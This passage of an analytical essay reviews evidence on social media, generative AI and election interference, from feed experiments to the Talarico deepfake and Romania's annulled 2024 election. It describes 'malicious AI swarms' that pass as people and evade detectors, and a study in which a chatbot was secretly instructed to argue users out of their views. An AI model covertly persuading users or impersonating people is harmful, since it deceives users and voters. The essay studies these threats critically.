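Piccardi and colleagues compare their effects to about three years of rising animosity in the United States. That describes the size well, but the study didn't measure how long the change lasts, since the final survey took place the day after the experiment. The effect must level off, fade, or both, because if 11 posts a day cooled feelings by another 2.5 degrees every week, they would cool them by about 130 degrees in a year, on a 100-degree scale.

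Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to a chronological feed or one ranked by X's algorithm for about seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right (interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they became less favourable towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their affective polarisation didn't change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on opinions or affective polarisation.

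The accounts people followed may explain why the effect went only one way. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. People who later switched the algorithm off still followed those accounts, so they kept seeing the posts. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who choose a chronological feed may simply react differently from people who don't.

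The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If that is right, the algorithm pushed the parties' supporters further apart on issues without making them dislike each other more. A study that measures only one of these kinds of polarisation can miss the other.

| Change | People in the study | Length | Feelings about the parties | Views on issues |
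|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 2,897 | 4 weeks | Gap 0.06 SD smaller, not significant | Polarisation down 0.10 SD |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 5 extra weeks | Gap 0.03 SD smaller, not significant | Effect within 0.04 SD of zero |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 5 extra weeks | Gap 0.03 SD smaller, not significant | Effect within 0.04 SD of zero |
| Chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
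| No reshared posts, Facebook | About 23,000 | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| Fewer hostile posts, X | 727 | 1 week | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer | – |
| More hostile posts, X | 529 | 1 week | Other party 2.5 degrees colder | – |
| Ranked feed switched on, X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | No significant change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
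| Ranked feed switched off, X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |

### Whole populations over years

None of these experiments can show what happens when an entire society takes up a network. In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied this for Twitter, which first became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in 2007. Counties that happened to have more early users connected with the festival still had more Twitter users years later, and Trump did slightly worse there in 2016 and 2020 than in otherwise similar counties. They estimate that 10% more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points.

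In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 and found that people's approval of their government fell as fast mobile internet coverage grew. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them.

These studies measured votes and trust in government, not affective polarisation, so they don't directly contradict the Meta experiments or show that those experiments missed large effects. Even if both had measured polarisation, their results could differ without either being wrong.

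The main reason is that experiments are short. Suppose Facebook alone had caused the whole long-term rise in affective polarisation, 0.021 standard deviations a year, and that five weeks away from it prevented five weeks' worth of the rise. The effect in the deactivation experiment would then have been 0.002 standard deviations. The experiment's margin of error was about 0.03, or 15 times as large. Even one of the biggest experiments in this field would therefore almost certainly have missed a slow process that had a large effect over 20 years.

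Someone who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it. Their friends repeat what they read there, and politicians and journalists still write for an audience that shares angry posts. In an experiment, these influences reach both the people who leave and the people who stay, so comparing the two groups can't measure their effect. Comparing regions captures at least the local influences. The Meta experiments also studied people who had used the platforms for years, whereas the spread of mobile internet brought in new users, who may be easier to influence.

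The population studies also have a weakness, because Twitter and mobile internet did not spread at random. Regions that got fast internet early may have differed from others in ways that also affected how people voted.

### From a whole feed to a sliver of it

People who deactivate their Facebook accounts no longer see anything there, including a campaign's posts, so the effect of leaving seems a natural upper limit on what a campaign could do on Facebook. Under some assumptions, that limit is very low. If one post in a thousand came from a campaign, and each was ten times as polarising as the average post, the campaign would be responsible for about 1% of Facebook's effect. At the top of the 2020 interval, that is 0.0006 standard deviations, or about 11 days of the long-term trend.

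The calculation works only if the rest of the feed doesn't reduce polarisation. Photographs of a colleague's children, for example, may make people a little fonder of someone who votes differently. If hostile posts raised polarisation by 0.10 standard deviations and everything else lowered it by 0.07, leaving Facebook would reduce it by only 0.03, and a campaign of purely hostile posts could exceed the supposed limit. Similarly, a network's overall effect on votes doesn't limit how much a campaign can do in the opposite direction. Fujiwara estimates that Twitter as a whole reduced support for Trump in 2016, while the Internet Research Agency was using it to help him.

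The average effect can also be small even when a few people are strongly affected. If a campaign raised polarisation by one standard deviation among 1% of users, the average would rise by 0.01 standard deviations, too little for the deactivation study to detect. Experiments that take content away are a poor guide to lasting influence. A campaign that persuades people to follow its accounts may keep influencing them long after a platform changes its algorithm, as the activists on X apparently did.

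The experiment that inserted hostile posts on X is a better guide, because it did roughly what a campaign does. Eleven posts a day is a small share of the 158 that the average participant saw, but it is a lot for a covert campaign to deliver. Over 76 days in 2016, Twitter counted 288 million views of election-related tweets from automated accounts linked to Russia, or about 3.8 million a day. At 11 views per person per day, that would have been enough to reach about 345,000 people, or 0.7% of the network's adult American users. If all of them had become 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party, average warmth towards the other party among those users would have fallen by less than 0.02 degrees.

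Even that is probably an overestimate, because it treats every one of those tweets as hostile and every reader as open to its influence. The Internet Research Agency's own posts mostly reached strong Republicans, who probably already disliked Democrats. A campaign's hostile posts also compete with those that real Americans write. Participants in the X experiment saw about 17 hostile posts a day before the intervention. If a troll's post takes the place of an equally nasty one from a sincere partisan, the reader ends up no angrier. So it is unsurprising that neither Eady's team nor Bail's detected a polarising effect of the Russian campaign, although neither study could have detected a very small one.

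The argument that a few people are enough is also much weaker for polarisation than for votes. About 39,000 voters switching sides in three states would have changed who became president in 2016, because an election has a threshold. Average hostility between the parties has no such threshold, so if 39,000 Americans came to loathe the other side, the average would rise by little more than their own small contribution to it.

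A campaign could most plausibly make a difference in a small community. In a town's Facebook group with a thousand members and little political argument, a few fake accounts could easily post 11 hostile messages a day, and they would compete with few sincere partisans. No experiment has tested this, and the results from X may not apply, because participants there had chosen to use a network full of politics.

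## Does generative AI remove the limits on small campaigns?

A few fake accounts might sour the mood in one town's Facebook group, but doing the same in a thousand towns would once have taken a large staff who knew each place. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and video on request, can now write the posts for very little money. How much this strengthens small campaigns depends on how much the work of writing had limited them.

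### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that AI can lift several of the limits on small campaigns. They note that in Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users received 70% of the posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions. They attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, since people who write posts by hand cost money, work slowly and can try only a few approaches.

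They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt as people respond, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. An older network of bots mostly repeats fixed scripts on a schedule. Schroeder and colleagues describe five advances that matter for influence campaigns:

1. One operator can run thousands of personas, which react to local events and synchronise with a central program from time to time.
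2. The software can map a social network, pick out receptive communities and write to each in its own idiom.
3. The accounts can pass as people, with realistic photographs, local slang and irregular hours, so they escape detectors that look for suspiciously similar behaviour.
4. The swarm can test many versions of a message and spread whichever gets the best response.
5. It can stay in a community for years and post around the clock.

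Their central worry is a "synthetic consensus". People judge what is true partly by how many others seem to believe it, which is sensible as long as the others made up their minds separately. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour has a 10% chance of being true, and that an independent person is twice as likely to repeat it if it is true than if it is false. Five independent posts should raise the reader's estimate to 78%. If one operator wrote all five, they should count as one post, which would raise it to only 18%. A swarm exploits this difference by making one operator's posts look independent. It can also put accounts on both sides of politics, so that the agreement seems to cross party lines.

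Only part of this has happened. Schroeder and colleagues report that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. They also describe the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that posts the same articles on hundreds of sites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. But they give no example of a complete swarm operating on a real network, and they call the routes from swarms to political harm "conditional claims".

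Their reading of 2016 is also open to doubt. The Internet Research Agency had plenty of posts, but they mostly reached strong Republicans, and more posts would probably have reached the same people. A swarm would do better only if it could find undecided voters and get them to pay attention to its accounts, an ability that is so far only predicted.

Testing messages is of limited use to a swarm's operator, who can see likes but not votes. If one version of a post gets likes from 2% of readers and another from 3%, showing each version to about 3,800 readers gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points in how readers vote would take about 3.9 million readers per version, and the operator would also have to find out how they voted. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that software could infer voting intentions from people's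 responses, but this could work only for people who reply.

### How persuasive is AI in conversation?

AI can also argue at length with one person at a time, which a troll farm could do only rarely. Early evidence on whether AI does this better than people was mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between humans and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

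A chatbot's persuasiveness depends partly on its instructions. In experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot given a basic instruction to persuade moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. With the second instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Later researchers cite a related study of voters, published by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* the same year, as evidence that AI can shift preferences between candidates as well as opinions on policy.

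*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

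| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

These are points on a scale of agreement, not percentages of people who changed sides. The AI figures combine results from six models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. Developers have since released stronger models, so the current gap may be wider.

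The chatbots seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote more. They averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the chatbots made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

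An AI account disguised as an ordinary user won't be convincing if it answers within a second, with 300 words and half a dozen statistics. To keep up the disguise, it has to write like a person, and then it loses its advantage over a skilled human. Even so, an operator whose fake accounts could each argue as well as a coached champion debater would have far better persuaders than the Internet Research Agency could hire.

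Most of the effect faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again for the researchers. Among these people, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. It is still impressive that one short conversation had any effect after so long.

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about a real petition. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with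 conversations about a neutral topic.

The conversations that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the model to supply information about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The extra signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This looks more like mobilisation than persuasion, so an election campaign might gain more from using AI to get its supporters to vote than to convert opponents.

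But signing a petition takes a minute and comes straight after the conversation, whereas voting may be weeks away. In the contest with human experts, a chatbot raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence for every £1 participants could give, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect.

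### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that people used for their own purposes and that inserted an argument when it could.

The researchers built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it, with tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other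 two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (95% interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (95% interval) | 1 point (−1.6 to +3.7) | 21 points (17 to 25) |
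| Median words on basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The open conversation had about ten times as much effect as the eight weeks of hidden argument. Calling the hidden argument's effect "significant" also overstates its certainty. It passed a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction, but its 95% interval just touches zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect.

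Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the hidden-argument group to encounter the topic of basic income at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested economic questions to the service for all three groups, and by the end 60% of the hidden-argument group had encountered the topic. The other 40% never did, although participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and the researchers had picked a subject that touches on work, money and AI. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

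Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, which implies an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people reached. Failing to reach people therefore accounts for a factor of two, and the weak effect of a passing remark accounts for a factor of about five. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

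Some of the effect may have worn off before the final survey. Among the 24% of people whose conversations gave an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before that survey, the hidden argument moved attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations. That comparison is less reliable because people's choice of what to talk about determined who was in this group.

Users with the secretly instructed chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue harder to get a bigger effect would probably lose users, and outsiders could detect this by asking the chatbot the same questions over time.

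The experiment covers one low-profile policy on which many Americans have no firm view. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a heated election. But they deliberately limited the models to one mention in a relevant conversation and didn't train them to be more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

For small campaigns on social networks, the bigger limitation is that chatbots and feeds reach people differently. A chatbot has to wait for its user to bring up something relevant, while the operator of a fake account can search for people who are already arguing about the election. But people who ask a chatbot a question usually want the answer, and they have no such reason to read a stranger's post. It is hard to say which difference matters more. Also, only the company that runs a chatbot, or someone who has broken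 into its systems, can give it secret instructions, so running a few hundred fake accounts doesn't give a campaign that ability.

Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close election. If everybody used such a chatbot and one voter in a hundred changed sides, the margin would move by two percentage points. A dominant AI company would then be a much more serious threat than a troll farm. However, the data are also compatible with no effect on support for the policy.

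People seldom ask chatbots about politics, which limits chatbots' chances to influence them. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which found that elections and voting made up about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%.

### Why reach matters more than skill

Tappin (2025) points out in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

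By that measure, AI's advantage over the debaters is modest. Its 13-point shift is about one and a half times their 8.3, so using AI instead of a champion debater has about the same effect as increasing the audience by half. A mediocre post that happens to reach a hundred times the usual audience gains far more.

The argument is weaker when AI changes the type of contact and not just the quality of the writing. One open conversation moved support for a basic income by 21 points, whereas ordinary campaign contact shortly before a general election moves about one voter in 800. Most of that difference comes from the subject and from measuring the effect immediately, but a 15-minute argument probably does persuade better than a leaflet. Very few people will spend that long on it unless somebody pays them, though. Tappin's point therefore still applies in a slightly different form, since the most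 persuasive kind of contact is also the hardest to give to a large audience.

### AI in real campaigns

Campaigns already use AI, and the best evidence is about the content they produce. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked website that adopted AI, and Schroeder and colleagues cite the study as evidence that propagandists can use AI to publish more without losing credibility. That saves the sponsor money, but maintaining a site's credibility does not make people more likely to come across it.

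Some operators have moved from posting to chatting. In their comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. They cite, among other sources, a September 2026 report by Anthropic on misuse of its models. Such reports can show what an operator asked a model to write, but they are less useful for measuring influence because the company can't see who read the results elsewhere or what those people did afterwards.

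The 2026 midterms gave foreign operators an opportunity to use these tools. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said in October that federal cooperation with state and industry partners was weakening just as AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread. But when Doppelgänger published a burst of fake posts that month, few real people responded, so volume alone seems to have achieved little for it.

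### The Talarico video

A fake video in the Texas Senate race reached many more people. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, an account on X posted the video, which falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, of abusing a student when he was a teacher. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the video was probably AI-generated and had an audience of more than 850,000 in its first day, before X suspended the account. *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026) cites the New York Times for a total of close to a million views. The number of people who saw it was probably lower.

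The social network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. The group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, during the 2024 campaign.

*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), published in an openly partisan newsletter, reports that the operators created the account in September under a real man's name and photograph, then waited a month before posting the video. Fifteen bots shared it at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers shared it too. If this is right, AI may have supplied the talking face, but much of the audience came from an account that already had many followers. The Russian posts of 2016 also depended on real users to share them.

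AI also helped to spread the story in a way that wasn't possible in 2016. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it. Brandt attributes this to a "data void", a period when a claim is circulating but no reliable source has yet published anything about it. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited without intending to influence the chatbots.

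Brandt argues that chatbots can take a false claim to a much broader audience than any meme could, but the evidence doesn't establish this. NewsGuard tested what the tools answered, but didn't measure how many voters asked. A chatbot can repeat the claim only to somebody who raises the subject, and few conversations are about elections. AI Overview may reach more people because it appears in ordinary Google searches. Brandt's argument about trust is stronger. People who ask about a rumour have often heard it already and want to check it, so a false confirmation reaches them when they are deciding whether to believe it.

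Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton by about 12 percentage points, or almost 1.2 million votes. He is the first Democrat Texans have elected to the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). To keep him out of office, the video would have had to switch about 600,000 of his voters to Paxton, and it failed to do so.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether the video moved any votes, since Talarico might have won by slightly more without it. If all 850,000 views had come from different Texans who hadn't yet voted, and the video had worked as well as ordinary campaign contact, it would have switched about 1,060 of them. A vivid accusation of a crime might work much better than a leaflet. If the video had worked ten times as well as ordinary contact, it would have switched about 10,600 voters and moved the margin by 0.2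 points.

In a closer state, 10,600 switchers could have changed the result. Clinton needed only 5,353 to win Michigan in 2016. But X has users all over the world, and if one view in ten came from a voter in the right state, the number of switchers falls to about 1,060. A similar video could therefore decide a contest as close as Michigan's only if it was unusually persuasive and had an unusually large share of its viewers in that state.

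The video was also one of many attacks on Talarico. In June, Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, reported that a conservative non-profit group had released AI-generated ads that distorted his words and positions. The ads were open about their origin, which shows that a campaign can use AI to mislead voters without hiding who it is. Domestic groups also have more money and better access to voters than Storm-1516 does.

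### What becomes cheap and what stays scarce

AI has largely removed the cost of writing. But a campaign that tried to win the 2016 election for Clinton by holding 14-minute conversations with Trump voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would still have needed 38,875 of them to switch to her, even with perfect targeting.

| Share of conversations that produce a lasting switch | Conversations needed | As a share of all voters in the three states |
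|---|---|---|
| 8% | 490,000 | 3.5% |
| 3% | 1.3 million | 9% |
| 1% | 3.9 million | 28% |

The two higher rates start from the 21-point effect of an open conversation about basic income. About 8 points would remain if that effect faded as much as the tuition video's did over five weeks, and about 3 if it faded as much as the chatbots' effects did over five to ten months. Voters care more about who becomes president than about basic income, so even 1% may be too high.

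About 80 people worked on the Internet Research Agency's American operation. If each had held one 15-minute conversation at a time for 40 hours a week, they would have needed nearly two years to hold 1.3 million conversations. Software could hold them all in a few days. But 1.3 million Trump supporters would still have had to agree to discuss politics with a stranger for that long, and AI doesn't make them more willing to do so.

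Language is no longer much of an obstacle either. A model can write in the slang of a place the operator has never visited, so clumsy phrasing is a much less reliable sign of a foreign campaign. This probably helps campaigns most in countries whose languages few foreign operators speak.

Generative AI has also made it easy to tailor messages to individuals, but tailoring may do little to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite several studies in which messages tailored by AI or by campaigns had modest effects. Tailoring could be more useful for discouraging people from voting. A false message about voting hours works only if it names the right polling place, and software can look up thousands of them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI swarms could be used for targeted voter suppression, though this is a projection.

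Trust is harder to create. A swarm's accounts could spend months being pleasant to people before mentioning politics, which no troll farm could afford to do on a large scale. The eight-week experiment offers a little evidence on this. Participants' trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. The hidden argument seemed to work somewhat better on participants who trusted the chatbot, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody in the experiment thought of the chatbot as a friend, so a fake person might do better. An operator may not need to hide the AI, since labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't reduced its effect in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

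An operator still has to get accounts past a platform's identity checks, and platforms may tighten those checks as AI improves. Opponents can use AI too. If both sides' chatbots are equally persuasive, the advantage goes to whoever can reach more voters, which is usually a party with a mailing list rather than a foreign troll farm. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the two sides would be evenly matched, because honest campaigners can't impersonate people and platforms tend to reward outrage. Outrage does attract attention, but mostly from people who have already chosen a side.

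The limits on reach are weakest in small communities. A swarm of 10,000 accounts would have been about 0.02% of Twitter's adult American users in 2016, far below the 2–4% that tipped the apparent climate of opinion in one simulation. If the same swarm were spread over 500 town groups of a thousand members each, it would make up about 2% of every group. With generative AI, one operator could now write for all 500 groups, which would once have needed hundreds of people. It is less certain that the groups would accept the accounts, because people in a small town are more likely than most to notice a supposed neighbour nobody has met.

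## How do courts and official inquiries judge whether interference mattered?

A court has to rule before the winner takes office, so unlike researchers, it can't wait for better data on whether a campaign changed the result. Its decision also affects millions of voters. Romania's Constitutional Court had to decide under these conditions in December 2024, when it annulled a presidential election after reports of a covert campaign on TikTok.

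### From 5% to 23%

If no candidate wins a majority in the first round of a Romanian presidential election, the top two go to a run-off. Călin Georgescu was an independent with nationalist and pro-Russian views who took no part in the television debates. His support in the polls averaged about 5%, according to OSW (2024), a Polish research institute, but he received the most votes in the first round on 24 November 2024.

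| Candidate | Exit polls | Official result | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu, independent | 16% | 22.94% | 2,120,401 |
| Elena Lasconi, Save Romania Union | 18% | 19.18% | 1,772,500 |
| Marcel Ciolacu, Social Democrat and prime minister | 25% | 19.15% | 1,769,760 |

These figures come from EDMO's *Undermining democracy*, an account of the election by a European network of fact-checkers and researchers. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount on 28 November. On 2 December it confirmed the result and allowed the run-off between Georgescu and Lasconi to go ahead on 8 December.

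On 4 December the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, declassified intelligence files about the campaign. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* reports that the files described 797 TikTok accounts that dated from 2016 and had recently become active again, another 25,000 that became active two weeks before the vote, and one account that had paid influencers $381,000. According to one file, a "state actor" might be coordinating the accounts. The files strongly implied that Russia was involved but contained no direct accusation that it was trying to swing the election.

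Two days later the court annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off.

### What the court decided

Nobody had asked for this second ruling. The judges acted on their own initiative and were unanimous. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) summarises their reasons, which didn't name Georgescu but were plainly about him:

- Posts promoting him lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on electoral advertising, which misled voters.
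- Opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence gave him an unfair advantage over the other candidates.
- He had declared that he spent nothing on his campaign, and the intelligence files contradicted this.

The judges concluded that these irregularities had distorted the vote, but didn't estimate how many votes had changed. Šlerka (2025), in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook*, points out that the intelligence service hadn't examined the effect on voting either.

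Lasconi, who had a place in the run-off, accused the court of "trampling on democracy". Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a legal commentary published the next day, called the decision extreme and stressed that the same judges had declined to annul the first round four days earlier. The change in between was the release of the declassified files, which the judges had two days to consider.

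Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his case without testing the evidence or deciding whether the annulment was justified. The right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights covers the choice of a legislature, and the court found that Romania's president has too little power over lawmaking to count as part of one.

### Who ran the TikTok campaign, and who paid for it?

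Investigators have since described several overlapping operations, most with no proven link to a foreign state. Prosecutors allege that one network of more than 20,000 accounts, created in 2022 and 2023, posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu. The computers controlling it had Turkish internet addresses, according to leaked documents that Šlerka cites. Prosecutors also described a second network of 25,000 accounts.

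DW's *Did TikTok influence Romania's presidential election?* (2024) reported that TikTok initially denied finding any covert interference. TikTok later disclosed that in December 2024 it had removed a network of 27,217 accounts that promoted Georgescu and the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), a nationalist party. The operators had used a seller of fake engagement. Together the accounts had 70,800 followers, or fewer than three each on average, so hardly anyone can have seen their own videos. If the accounts mattered, it was because their comments appeared under other people's videos or because their activity led TikTok's algorithm to recommend Georgescu more widely. Neither TikTok nor the Romanian authorities have published a measurement of the effect on recommendations.

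Such activity is cheap. Šlerka's newsroom bought a thousand likes for a cat video through a website that prosecutors had linked to the campaign. The likes cost less than €3 and arrived within minutes.

The best-documented funder is Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman charged with 265 counts of bribing voters. Prosecutors allege that between March 2024 and January 2025 he gave 265 people about $880,000 in virtual gifts on TikTok, which they could convert into cash, and sent them smaller sums by bank transfer. The total overstates what could have influenced the election, because the period runs for two months after the vote and TikTok keeps 50% to 70% of each gift's value. Still, it is a lot of money from one supporter of a candidate who reported no spending.

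Another part of the campaign for Georgescu seems to have started as a campaign for the National Liberal Party (PNL), which was in the governing coalition and had its own presidential candidate. A public relations agency, Kensington Communication, ran the PNL campaign through the influencer marketplace FameUp, using about 130 influencers with a combined eight million followers. The agency says its aim was to encourage people to vote. At some point the hashtag changed from "balance and seriousness" to "balance and verticality", and hundreds of comments recommending Georgescu appeared under the influencers' posts. Kensington filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown. FameUp denied working with Georgescu or promoting any candidate.

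The intelligence files treated influencers paid through FameUp as part of Georgescu's campaign. If Romanian journalists and the tax authority are right about who commissioned the posts, a governing party unintentionally paid for some of the publicity the files described. That would weaken the case for a single foreign operation, but it wouldn't make the publicity any less effective.

A South African firm, FA Agency, also offered influencers €1,000 to share a video promoting Georgescu. Le Monde traced it to a Polish branch of a company that advertises online casinos, but the client remains unknown. Šlerka wrote that by May 2025 nobody had been able to prove the Russian involvement the intelligence service had suggested.

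### How many of Georgescu's votes came from the campaign?

Georgescu's audience grew at the same time as his support. His TikTok following rose from about 20,000 at the start of November to more than 540,000 at the end. In the week beginning 18 November, his videos gained 52 million views, about six times the weekly average since September. The Romanian presidency considers the effect on the vote obvious because Georgescu was polling at 3% two weeks before the election and finished with 23%, as Rachieru (2026) reports in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*.

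That comparison assumes the polls were right. The exit polls are a useful check because their respondents had just voted, so a late change of mind can't explain any error. They still put Georgescu at 16%, about seven points too low. They exclude Romanians who voted abroad, where he did especially well, but those voters explain only a small part of the gap. Many of his supporters must have avoided the interviewers or given a different answer.

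Earlier polls probably missed some of the same voters. An AtlasIntel poll put him at 6.2% between 15 and 20 November. If it undercounted his voters by the same proportion as the exit polls did, his real support was about 9%. Polling error would then explain only a small part of his rise, and a late surge of about 14 points still looks likely.

TikTok could have caused much of that surge. About nine million of Romania's 19 million people use it, and persuasion works best when voters know little about a candidate. In a survey by the polling firm Survation for the campaign group Global Witness, 73% of TikTok users aged 18 to 35 recalled seeing content about Georgescu often or very often before the vote. But people also look up a candidate because they have begun to like him, so his growing support caused some of the views.

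Georgescu's votes did not come mainly from young people either. DW reports that just under a third of voters aged 18 to 24 chose him. Roughly 1.4 million Romanians are that age, so if half of them voted, they supplied about one in nine of his votes.

Many Romanians also had reasons to vote against the established parties. Prices were rising, and the two largest parties were governing together, so people angry with one had little reason to turn to the other. In a 2024 survey that Šlerka cites, up to 90% of young Romanians considered politicians dishonest. Anda Iulia Solea, a cybercrime researcher whom the Wilson Center quotes, thinks frustration with the mainstream parties largely drove Georgescu's popularity. On 1 December, before the files were public, three nationalist parties won about 32% of the vote in the parliamentary election. Georgescu and AUR's leader, George Simion, had together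 won about 37% a week earlier. It is hard to attribute that many votes to fake comments, although some of the fake accounts promoted AUR too.

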